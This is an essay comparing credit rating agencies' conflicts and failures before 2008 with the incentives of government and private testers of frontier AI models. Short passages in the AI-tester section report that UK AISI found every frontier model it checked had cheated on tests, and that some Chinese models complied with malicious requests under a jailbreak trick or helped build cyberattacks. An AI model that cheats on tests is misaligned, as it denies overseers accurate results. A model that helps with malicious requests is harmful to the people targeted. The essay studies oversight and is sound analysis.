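After the decision, bond yields moved in the direction the DBRS ratings implied. A company's borrowing cost fell by about 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt, for each step its DBRS rating was above its ratings from the other recognized agencies. The effect was larger for bonds near the boundary between investment grade and junk, where many rules set their limits. The effect came mainly from companies that DBRS rated higher than its competitors did.

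This finding is the best evidence that legal status has a value separate from information. The effect was concentrated near a legal boundary, which would be hard to explain if investors had taken the SEC's decision as an endorsement of DBRS's judgment. Partnoy comes closer to claiming that ratings contained no information, which the study doesn't show. Investors bought ratings for more than 20 years before the first rule, and lower-rated bonds have long defaulted more often. Partnoy replies that anyone who follows market prices and the news could produce ratings with the same pattern.

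The agencies' growth is weaker evidence. According to a 1974 report quoted in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, Moody's never employed more than four people between 1920 and 1935. By 1995 it had 560 analysts and S&P had 800. Partnoy attributes the agencies' prosperity to the rules, but the agencies had also started charging issuers only a few years before the SEC recognized them. Sylla dates the hiring to the start of those charges.

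In 1995 Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president of Moody's, told an audience at the SEC that regulators' use of ratings was causing "a chronic sickness" in the industry. Partnoy found it odd that a leading agency would object to rules that protected it from competition. He suggested that Moody's expected to do well in an open market and feared further regulation.

The Mercatus Center paper argues that regulators should stop relying on ratings and make each institution justify the safety of the bonds it holds, using any advisers it can show to be reliable. White accepts that reputation and economies of scale would always have kept the number of large agencies small. The 2006 reform admitted more agencies, but recognized agencies' ratings still carried legal weight. White hopes that without this privilege, agencies would have to compete for investors' trust.

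### When a downgrade forces a sale

Hard-wiring means writing an assessor's verdict into laws, rules or contracts so that consequences follow automatically. It is most dangerous when the verdict changes. If an agency lowered a securitized asset from AAA to BB, a bank that held $100 million of it needed $16 million of capital instead of $1.6 million. The bank had to find another $14.4 million of capital or sell the asset. Other banks that held the asset faced the same choice at the same time, and their sales would lower its price further.

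In 1989 Congress extended the ban on holding junk bonds to savings institutions, which had to sell their substantial holdings. White says this caused a major slump in the junk bond market, although the bonds themselves had not changed.

Private contracts contained similar triggers. MBIA insured bonds against default, and a bond with its insurance took on MBIA's AAA rating. In June 2008 Moody's lowered the rating of MBIA's main insurance company by five steps, from Aaa to A2. That was still well within investment grade, but MBIA estimated that its contracts would require $7.4 billion in collateral and early repayments. It had enough assets to pay. The downgrade also lowered the ratings of many bonds MBIA insured, including bonds issued by towns and cities with no connection to subprime lending.

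AIG did not have enough cash. It had sold insurance on CDOs under contracts that required it to hand over collateral if the CDOs lost value or its own rating fell. On September 15, 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three agencies downgraded AIG. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, this triggered demands for about $13 billion more collateral, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Falling CDO prices had already cost AIG many billions in collateral, and the downgrades added to these existing problems by requiring more cash on the day it was least able to borrow.

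The agencies could foresee these consequences, so they had a reason to delay a downgrade that could ruin a company. The delay would then make the eventual downgrade larger. White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that regulation had put three agencies at the center of the bond market, which "virtually guaranteed" that their mistakes would have serious consequences.

### Removing ratings from federal rules

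In 2010 Congress adopted much of what Partnoy and White had recommended. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to replace the references to ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Partnoy (2017) examines the results in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*

He considers the bank regulators' work the best example of success. A bank must now establish for itself that a bond's issuer has "an adequate capacity" to make its payments for the life of the bond. The bank can consult ratings, but it must also document other evidence and make the final decision. Credit unions received similar guidance. The SEC told money market funds to decide whether a debt presents minimal credit risk by considering the issuer's finances, sources of cash, ability to survive bad conditions and competitive position.

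Regulators replaced ratings with a formula for setting the capital that banks hold against securitized assets. Its inputs include the capital required for the underlying loans, the share of loans in serious arrears and the tranche's position in the deal. For a senior tranche with 20% of an ordinary mortgage pool beneath it and no loans in arrears, the formula gives the minimum risk weight of 20%, so $100 million still requires $1.6 million. If a fifth of the loans are in serious arrears, the requirement rises to about $2.9 million, whether or not an agency downgrades the tranche. But every bank uses the same formula, so a mistake in it would affect them all.

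In his 1999 article, Partnoy proposed that regulators use credit spreads, the extra yield investors demand on a risky bond, instead of ratings. Market prices do react faster than ratings, as the ABX index did in 2007. But spreads on mortgage CDOs narrowed during the boom, so a rule based on them would have required banks to hold little capital in 2006 and a great deal in 2008, when they had the least.

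Many references to ratings remained. In 2017, federal law still required investment-grade ratings for certain highway and water projects, and in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission had adopted a new rule that relied on a BBB- rating. The act did not apply to state laws or to international agreements on bank capital.

Congress also tried to make the agencies easier to sue by ending their exemption from liability for ratings quoted in an issuer's offering documents. The agencies responded in July 2010 by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required the offering documents for many asset-backed securities to disclose ratings, so issuers couldn't sell new ones to the public. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the disclosure requirement, at first temporarily and then indefinitely. Partnoy says the SEC undid what Congress had decided. The SEC was also in a weak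 position, because its own rules let the agencies close a market by withholding consent.

### An assessor chosen by the insurance regulators

The state regulators who oversee American insurers, and who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), had also based capital requirements on ratings. The mass downgrades would have roughly quadrupled the capital that insurers needed for mortgage securities in 2009. Instead of imposing that increase, the regulators stopped using ratings for these securities and commissioned the asset manager PIMCO to estimate the expected losses on those backed by home loans. From 2010, BlackRock did the same for securities backed by commercial mortgages.

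Issuers had no say in who made the estimates, so they couldn't shop for a better one or threaten to take their business elsewhere. PIMCO and BlackRock had conflicts of interest, since both managed large investments in the same kinds of securities, but neither depended on the issuers for its fee.

The regulators also began comparing the expected loss with the value at which an insurer carried the security in its accounts. Suppose PIMCO expected a bond with a face value of $100 to repay $70. If an insurer still valued the bond at $100, the bond fell into the worst capital category. It fell into the best category if the insurer had written it down to $70 or bought it at that price, and a life insurer then needed capital of only 0.4% of the $70, or 28 cents.

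This makes some sense, because an insurer that has already recognized a loss shouldn't need capital to cover it again. But capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected. One bond might be almost certain to repay $70, while another is equally likely to repay $100 or $40. Both have the same expected loss and needed 28 cents of capital, yet the insurer could easily lose $30 on the second.

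Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, found that by 2012 the new system required $3.73 billion of capital for insurers' mortgage securities, whereas the old one would have required $19.36 billion. The new requirements were enough to cover expected losses but not adverse outcomes. Becker and Opp also compared these securities with other kinds of assets, whose rules had not changed, and found that insurers took more risk in response to the reform.

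Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, also found that the reform had the benefit of reducing the forced selling that ratings-based rules can cause, because insurers were less likely to sell mortgage securities in distress under the new system. But it also let insurers buy more low-rated mortgage securities while holding much less capital against them.

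The new rule was therefore lenient even though issuers no longer chose the assessor. Most of the leniency that Becker and Opp describe came from how the regulators used the estimates of expected losses, and it would have remained even if those estimates had been perfectly accurate. The regulators also had a reason to accept a lenient system, since insurers would have needed far more capital under the old one in the middle of a crisis.

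Insurance regulators still use agency ratings for many other bonds, and some of these ratings are given in private letters that only the issuer and selected investors see. After the regulators refined the capital charges for bonds in 2021, the life insurers that lost most from the change bought more privately rated bonds. These bonds' ratings appear inflated compared with those of similar public bonds. Insurance Business' *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights* reports proposals to treat the private letters more strictly.

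### What private investors still require

Many investors kept their own rating requirements after Congress acted. In 2015 CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, limited its outside rating agencies to Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and required its bond program to maintain an average rating of single A. Los Angeles County's investment policy set minimum ratings for several kinds of debt. Many lenders accepted asset-backed securities as collateral for short-term loans only if the securities were rated AAA.

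The agencies also remained very profitable. Moody's had an operating margin of 42% in 2015. Its share price rose about 355% between the signing of the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 and January 2017, while the S&P 500 index rose 112%.

Partnoy attributes investors' continued reliance on ratings to "stickiness". Decades of rules led them to depend on ratings, and they now find it hard to stop. He wants regulators to help them change, as the bank regulators did. But the agencies' success after 2010 counts against the strong form of his theory. If ratings were worth buying mainly for the regulatory permission that came with them, removing many of those permissions should have hurt the agencies. Partnoy can answer that many references to ratings remained in the rules and that habits change slowly, but this makes the theory hard to test.

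Financial regulators generally don't tell ordinary companies how to invest their spare cash, but many corporate treasurers require minimum ratings anyway. A 2012 survey by an investment adviser, which Partnoy cites, found that most of its clients required a rating of at least single A. Slightly more of them required AA or AAA than in 2009, even though thousands of AAA ratings had recently failed. A minimum rating still gave these companies a simple way to limit what their staff could buy, and the limit was easy to defend if an investment went wrong.

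## The view that ratings mattered less than is usually said

Some economists doubt that inaccurate ratings did great harm, which is a premise of the explanations based on fees, models and laws. Most AAA mortgage securities eventually repaid nearly all their principal, and these economists attribute the crisis to widespread faith in house prices and a run on the short-term loans that banks used to pay for their bonds. Their case is strong for mortgage securities but much weaker for CDOs.

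### What AAA mortgage securities lost

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, gathered data on 143,232 American mortgage securities, essentially all those without a government agency's guarantee. For those issued up to 2008, they added up the principal investors had lost by the end of 2013. AAA securities had lost 2.3% on average, and AAA securities backed by subprime loans had lost only 0.42%. The table gives the average loss on AAA securities by kind of loan and year of issue. Alt-A loans fell between prime and subprime and were often made without full proof of the borrower's income.

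| Loans behind the AAA securities | Issued before 2003 | Issued 2003–2005 | Issued 2006–2008 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Alt-A | 0.0% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Subprime | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The subprime securities probably did best because they had the most protection. According to *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), losses on a pool of mostly subprime loans had to reach about 23% on average before the AAA tranches lost anything, compared with 6% for pools of prime and Alt-A loans. If a foreclosure costs the lender half the loan, 46% of the borrowers in a subprime pool could lose their homes before AAA holders lost money, compared with 12% in the other pools. The agencies had required thick protection only where the loans looked bad, which left the prime and Alt-A pools with too little.

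Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was modest. About 75% of these securities had lost little or nothing by the end of 2013. The researchers also used credit scores and other loan data to look for AAA securities that were riskier than the average AA security. They found that 40% of the AAA securities were riskier when any loss counted, but just 3% were when only losses above 10% counted.

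"Modest" seems too weak a word for how far these securities fell short of their grade. The Moody's table that Ospina and Uhlig use puts the expected ten-year loss on an Aaa bond at 0.0055%. The average AAA security lost 2.2%, about 400 times that figure, and even the subprime ones lost more than 70 times that figure. Ospina and Uhlig accept that a 2.2% loss would suit a BBB security, and say they call the record "ok" only in comparison with popular accounts of the crisis. Their second test compares one grade with another, so the agencies could have passed it while rating everything far too generously. They also cautiously agree that rating standards slipped before the crisis.

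### Why so many downgrades led to such small losses

By February 2010, more than 90% of the AAA subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 had been downgraded to junk, yet such securities went on to lose less than 1% by the end of 2013. One reason is that a fairly small expected loss is enough to make a bond junk. On Moody's table, a bond at the bottom of investment grade should lose about 3.35% over ten years, so a bond whose holders can expect to get back 95% of their principal is already junk.

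The other reason is that in 2009 nobody knew how far up the deals the losses would reach. A reader commenting on *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited*, a post on a statistics blog, pointed out that the recovery happened to come before losses had reached far into the AAA tranches. The margin may have been thin. Foote, Gerardi and Willen's *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) cites a forecast that one group of subprime deals, made up largely of loans from late 2005, would lose about 22%. That is almost as much as the average AAA tranche's protection, although spare interest from the loans could absorb some losses too.

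Government policy helped limit the losses. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero in late 2008, and the government rescued several large financial firms. Lower rates also limited payments on adjustable-rate loans. The rate on a typical subprime loan from January 2005 rose from 7.5% to 11.4% after two years, but when loans from January 2007 reached two years, the formula in their contracts gave a rate below the starting one.

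That benefit may have been small, because Foote and colleagues found that defaults had not risen when interest rates on the 2005 loans jumped. But that was in early 2007, when many borrowers could still refinance, and far fewer could by 2009. Nobody can observe what AAA holders would have lost without low rates and rescues, so the 2.3% figure makes the original ratings look better than they were by an unknown amount.

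### Optimism that buyers shared

Foote and colleagues argue that investors and banks bought mortgage securities because they expected house prices to keep rising, and that they did not need a rating agency to persuade them. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published estimates that a new subprime pool would lose 1% to 6% if house prices rose by 5% a year or more, 11.1% if they stayed flat, and 17.1% if they fell by 5% a year. Only the last case threatened any AAA tranches, and the analysts gave it a probability of 5%.

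The loss estimates turned out to be roughly right for a market in which prices fell even faster, but the analysts got the probabilities wrong. Investors could make similar calculations themselves, because issuers published monthly data on every loan in a pool and standard software could work out what each tranche would receive. Foote and colleagues therefore doubt that bad ratings hid the risk from investors.

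The people who made the securities also lost heavily on them. Executives at Bear Stearns, which was involved in every stage of subprime lending, had put their own money into two of the firm's hedge funds that failed in 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the banks and insurers with the largest CDO losses "had believed their own models". Foote and colleagues also calculate that if lenders had been required to keep 5% of the risk on all the subprime loans made in 2006 and 2007, together they would have lost about $14 billion on that share. At least eight firms each lost more than that without such a requirement.

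The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages and who made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities. He relied mainly on a simple comparison of house prices with their past trend, which implied that prices would fall by almost 40%.

Many well-informed people were wrong about house prices, but they may not have bought the same bonds without the ratings. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, bought between 30% and 40% of subprime securities in most of the boom years, and they could buy only AAA tranches, however optimistic their managers were.

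Griffin (2020) argues in *Ten Years of Evidence* that ordinary AAA investors, such as pension funds and insurers, bought mainly because of the rating. They could not have safely relied on the published loan data either. Griffin cites a finding that 48.8% of the loans had an inflated appraisal, a hidden second mortgage or a false statement that the owner would live in the house. Yields on AAA mortgage securities didn't reflect this misreporting, which suggests that buyers didn't know about it.

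Griffin also disputes that the banks were simply optimistic. They had better data than investors, and several bet against the lower tranches of mortgage securities while holding AAA tranches of CDOs that they hoped to sell in time. On this account, they lost money because the market collapsed before they could sell. Griffin owns a firm that consults on mortgage fraud cases and another that is in litigation against banks, and so has an interest in the question, but acknowledges that researchers disagree on whether top bankers saw the crisis coming. The Lehman estimates also suggest that false loan data misled analysts less than their faith in house prices did.

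### A run on short-term funding

Even large losses on mortgages do not have to cause a banking crisis, just as the fall in technology shares after 2000 did not cause one. Gary Gorton and several co-authors argue that the 2008 crisis came from the way banks had financed their bonds.

Banks borrowed much of the money in the repo market. In a repo, a bank sells a bond and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a short loan secured by the bond. The lender advances a little less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. Suppose a bank holds bonds worth $100 million and the haircut is 2%. It can borrow $98 million and needs only $2 million of its own. If the bonds' price then falls by 10% and worried lenders raise the haircut to 20%, it can borrow only $72 million. It has to find $26 million at once or sell bonds, even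 though none of the borrowers behind the bonds has missed a payment.

In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, Gorton and Metrick found that as doubts about the banks grew, haircuts rose and the prices of many bonds fell, including bonds unrelated to housing. They conclude that falling prices and rising haircuts left the American banking system effectively insolvent. If this is right, a moderate loss on mortgages became a disaster because of how banks borrowed, and more accurate mortgage ratings would not have fixed that weakness.

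Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020) acknowledge in *Who Ran on Repo?* that important details of the run remain unclear because many of the lenders were lightly regulated or unregulated. ICMA, a trade association whose members include repo dealers, argues that Gorton and Metrick calibrated their model wrongly.

A run also needs a trigger, and ratings are a plausible one. Griffin stresses that trust in the ratings of structured securities collapsed before the banks got into trouble. An index of AAA subprime securities issued in 2007 lost 75% of its value and had recovered to only half its original level by the end of 2013. Its price fell far more than the eventual losses on AAA subprime securities justified. Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2013), in *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*, describe a similar gap for CDOs, which hardly traded and seemed to sell for much less than they were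 worth. They suggest that buyers held back because the owners knew more about what the CDOs contained.

Investors who had relied on a rating had little other information about the bonds once they stopped trusting it. The ratings may therefore have made the panic worse even where the bonds were fairly sound. An investor with no debts could wait for repayment, but a bank that had borrowed against the bonds could not, and AIG faced huge collateral calls as prices fell.

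### The CDOs that the figures leave out

Ospina and Uhlig's data cover mortgage securities but not the CDOs built from them. Cordell and colleagues identified 727 such CDOs, worth $641 billion when issued, and estimated that investors would lose $420 billion, or 65%. The most senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average, and the median junior AAA tranche lost everything.

These losses came from the same loans. An 8% loss on a subprime pool was enough to wipe out the BBB tranches that went into the riskier CDOs. In early 2007, analysts generally expected losses of 3% to 5%. If the pools lost 15%, their AAA tranches would typically lose nothing, but a CDO built entirely from their BBB tranches would be worthless, including its AAA part.

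CDOs also multiplied the exposure to subprime bonds. Issuers could add contracts that paid out as if the CDO owned a particular bond, so CDOs ended up with $140 billion of exposure to $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds. Each contract had a winner as well as a loser. Paulson won on many of them, but the losers included banks at the center of the financial system.

Foote and colleagues agree that the agencies' main failure was in rating CDOs. They doubt that fees explain it, because issuers also paid for the mortgage ratings, which were much better. Griffin cites research showing that ratings were less accurate for more complex securities, where analysts had more room for judgment, so fees may have done more damage there.

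Foote and colleagues point instead to how firms divided the work. Mortgage analysts could estimate how a fall in house prices would affect each loan, while CDO analysts worked separately and relied on past correlations between bonds. At UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall would wipe out the BBB tranches of subprime deals, while the bank was creating and buying CDOs made of those tranches. This is hard to explain by shared optimism alone. The bank may have been confident about house prices, but it was taking a risk that its mortgage analysts had described and its CDO business had apparently ignored.

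### Whether better ratings would have prevented the crisis

Griffin thinks that accurate ratings would have drastically changed the economics of CDOs, because investors would no longer have bought their senior tranches as safe bonds. Less money might then have gone into risky mortgages, and house prices might have risen less. Between 2003 and 2006, prices rose by 60.9% in areas where lenders with a record of misreporting had a large share of the market, and by 25.9% where they had a small share. Prices then fell by 32.5% in the first group and 5.4% in the second. Griffin accepts that these comparisons do not prove that easy credit drove prices up, but if it did, the ratings helped to create the optimism that Foote and colleagues treat as the cause.

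Foote and colleagues reply that speculative bubbles, such as the one in Florida land in the 1920s, have formed without mortgage securities or lenient ratings. Lenders had also been selling their mortgages and making loans with little paperwork for many years before 2000 without causing a national housing bubble, so something else must have changed. But Foote and colleagues admit they cannot explain why the optimism took hold when it did.

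Researchers are unlikely to settle whether the ratings caused the boom or only reflected it, because nobody can rerun the decade with stricter agencies. There is better evidence that the ratings spread the damage. They brought in investors who would not or could not otherwise have bought the bonds, and they let banks hold AAA tranches of CDOs with borrowed money and little capital.

How widely the agencies' beliefs were shared affects what we can learn from them about assessors of other risks, including AI. If nearly everyone believed that house prices would not fall across the country, replacing the agencies would have changed little. A public rating office would have taken no fees from issuers, but it would probably have hired people with the same training, given them the same data and reached similar conclusions. Foote and colleagues compare the crisis to an earthquake, which nobody can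 predict but which does much less harm where buildings are strong. The AAA subprime tranches were fairly strong in this sense, because their thick protection against losses saved investors from most of the consequences of a bad forecast.

A better assessor could have made more difference to the CDOs, because reports like those from UBS gave good reason to refuse most of their AAA ratings.

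## Whether a government tester has incentives to be lenient

If fees corrupted the credit ratings, a government tester should do better. Taxpayers pay it the same amount whatever it finds. A developer that dislikes the result can't shop for a more lenient tester, so the government tester doesn't need to cater to developers to keep their business. The rating agencies' record supports this argument. S&P's ratings rose after issuers began paying for them, and at one agency, the staff who monitored old deals made harsher assumptions than the staff who rated new ones.

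Some public supervisors of American banks were lenient for years before 2008. An assessor can want things other than fees from the companies it assesses.

### Public supervisors of banks

One lenient supervisor, the federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), did collect fees from the savings institutions it oversaw. The largest was Washington Mutual, and Levin told a Senate hearing in April 2010 that its fees covered 12% to 15% of the agency's budget. In a 2007 email to staff, the agency's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent." OTS examiners criticized the bank's lending standards five years in a row, and each year the bank promised to improve. The agency could have fined the bank or ordered it to change, but it took no enforcement action until 2008, the year the bank failed.

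Banks could also change supervisors. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2007 after its previous federal supervisors had become more critical of its appraisals and its option ARMs. Although the OTS was a government agency, it collected fees from the institutions it supervised and competed with other regulators for them, much as Moody's competed for paying customers. A tester funded by taxes and without competitors would avoid both problems.

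The fees may not fully explain the agency's weakness. Its examiners saw the bad lending at Washington Mutual, but the agency responded leniently. In 2005 its lead examiner at the bank wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" the bank, because the lending had not yet caused real losses. An AI tester could easily end up in the same position, with evidence of a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone.

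Better evidence comes from banks that had two supervisors. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. The turns follow a set schedule, so a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two kinds of supervisor at the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

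Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which indicates real concern about a bank. They made only 45% of upgrades, so state supervisors partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state supervisors was widest in the management rating, which probably leaves examiners the most room for judgment.

The state supervisors seem to have been too lenient, rather than the federal supervisors too strict. In states where supervisors were most lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the money the government lent them in the crisis. Individual banks with a larger gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to get into severe trouble later.

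Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment had the largest effect on leniency, with state supervisors going easier on banks when the local economy was weak. Supervisors with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient, although the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* says that resources mattered only "to some extent". The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks.

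So officials can be lenient because they care about the economy around them, even if they gain nothing personally. The study is an imperfect guide to a tester that charges no fees, since state supervisors charge the banks they oversee and compete with federal supervisors to oversee them. But a national AI tester is in a similar position to a state bank supervisor if its government is counting on a few AI companies for growth.

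### Access and staff

The British and American testers need developers' consent to examine a model before release. Although a developer can't cut a tester's budget, it can withhold its next model, and a tester with no new models has little to do. To keep its access, the tester may soften its findings or agree not to publish them.

The terms of access therefore matter, and in the United States they have changed under political direction. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's center, announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the center had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. In an August letter to the Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select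 committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the center had since removed documents about its testing agreements. Without seeing the agreements, outsiders can't tell how much say developers have over what the center tests or publishes.

A tester that depends on developers' consent isn't always timid. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July that every frontier model it had checked for cheating had cheated. The White House, not an offended developer, interrupted the institute's access in September.

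The two countries' testers have also produced very different results on the same models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at what OpenAI and Anthropic published about the testing of several recent models. The companies' documents list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. Leniency may explain the difference, but the center also has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and it may have reported problems that the developers didn't credit to it. Outsiders can't easily tell a lenient tester from one without enough skilled staff, and the risk to the public is the same in both cases.

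A government tester's skilled staff mostly come from the developers, and many could expect to return. An examiner who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to offend it. The bank study found no sign of this, but AI testers recruit from a much smaller group of employers, so the finding may not carry over.

Ties to a developer can also work against the developer. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as the center's director in April. Khanna writes that many people attribute his removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. If they are right, a tester's staff may have to worry more about which company the government dislikes than about their own next job.

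### American tests of Chinese models

A government may want its own country's companies to look good. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the best available test of this, because the administration ordered them in its AI plan and officials were open about the result they hoped for.

The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost and security. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying it was clear "that American AI dominates" and described the center as part of an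 effort to advance American leadership in AI. One wouldn't expect a neutral laboratory to introduce its results this way, but the boasting doesn't make the measurements wrong.

The next year's reports are more mixed. CAISI (2026) estimated that a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. The table compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the two American models it matched according to DeepSeek's figures.

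| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 79% | 74% |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 72% | 74% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (average of three contests) | 94% | 96% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46% | 32% |
| Translating software (PortBench) | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 63% | 46% |

The two models are nearly level on science and mathematics and fairly close on software repairs, so most of the gap comes from the last three rows. CAISI built two of those three benchmarks, and outsiders can't see the questions in PortBench or in the version of ARC-AGI-2 that it used. Keeping questions private has a legitimate purpose, since a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen, but a suspicious reader could still conclude that the center chose tests that favor American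 models. Because the center committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, it couldn't pick the most flattering tests afterwards, though it could have chosen a biased set from the start.

The same report found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result that a tester trying to promote American products could have left out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favorable still. It found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably the best model with downloadable weights at its release, and that no publicly available attack could hijack it. For the mathematics questions, the testers used a prompt supplied by the developer, without which the model's scores would have been 5% to 10% lower. They also reproduced two of the developer's own results to check that they were running the model correctly. But in one set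 of tasks GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop working cyberattacks, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

Britain's involvement provides a partial check. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that a model from a third Chinese developer completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The British institute is an ally's agency and so not neutral, but it would have had little reason to endorse a result that it thought Washington had slanted.

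The center's choices about what to publish therefore show national interest more clearly than its measurements do. In June, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Yet the center published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. These reports examine Chinese models in detail and use American ones mainly for comparison, so they would not show whether the center is lenient toward American developers.

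Political pressure may not always favor American companies. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government propaganda far more often than American models did, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese. Khanna complained in August that the center had reportedly stopped publishing such findings, which spared Chinese developers some embarrassment. Whatever the reason, a tester that answers to politicians may become more or less strict as their priorities change. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials into the White House, which would make political pressure easier to apply.

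### Setting the standard and applying it

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected to the American cyber tests because nobody outside can catch errors when the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. The same arrangement makes leniency easy to hide. Suppose a model scores 65 on the classified benchmark and the threshold is 60, so the model is covered and the government asks for early access. Raising the threshold to 70 would exempt the model without anyone altering its score. Insurance regulators did something similar when they replaced credit ratings with independent estimates from PIMCO but combined them with a lenient capital rule.

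The NSA could equally have an interest in a lower threshold, which would give the government early access to more models. An intelligence agency might want that access for its own purposes. Either way, the agency's interests would affect the result, and developers and the public couldn't tell by how much.

Liu also criticizes the lack of published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive a model first. Without such criteria, officials could favor particular companies, even if they applied the benchmark fairly. Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on the functions a partner performs.

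### Certifiers that developers pay

Private certifiers would bring back the conflict of interest that a government tester avoids, because under most proposals developers would choose and pay them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) support private auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but acknowledge that developers who open their systems to outside assessors can already influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

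They propose several safeguards:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favorable auditor.
- People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", working to standards that the government approves, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

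Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the tests a developer had selected. Developers could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

The rating agencies' experience suggests the details of the standard terms will matter a great deal. Under Cuomo's 2008 agreement, banks could still avoid strict agencies and hide opinions they disliked. Standard terms for AI audits would have to make developers disclose every audit they begin, including any they abandon. Even then, a developer could avoid auditors with a strict reputation.

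Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but do not settle on one. Many of them work for organizations that assess AI models or might audit developers, so they have an interest in the growth of private auditing. They still recommend rules that would restrict their own employers. An auditor of auditors could do the most good if it repeated some audits itself instead of only checking the paperwork.

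### Making insurers bear the cost

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, proposes replacing developer-paid certifiers with compulsory liability insurance, so that a lenient insurer would lose its own money. Another essay from the institute argues that insurers sometimes demand more care than their customers would choose. For example, making a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors. The homeowner gains nothing from their safety, but an insurer that covers the whole neighborhood does, so it has a reason to encourage the work. An insurer of several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

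Washington Mutual offers some support for this idea. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured the bank's deposits and stood to lose heavily if it failed. The FDIC pressed for a lower rating while the OTS resisted, and a week before the bank closed, the FDIC downgraded it on its own. But from 2006 the OTS had kept FDIC staff out of an examination and refused them access to loan files. An insurer needs this kind of access to judge its risk.

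The main objection is that private insurers can't price or cover the worst losses. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which makes the expected damage $1 billion a year. An insurer with $20 billion of capital can't lose more than $20 billion, so its expected loss is at most $20 million a year. A premium based on that figure would reflect 2% of the expected damage, and the insurer would have little reason to care about the rest.

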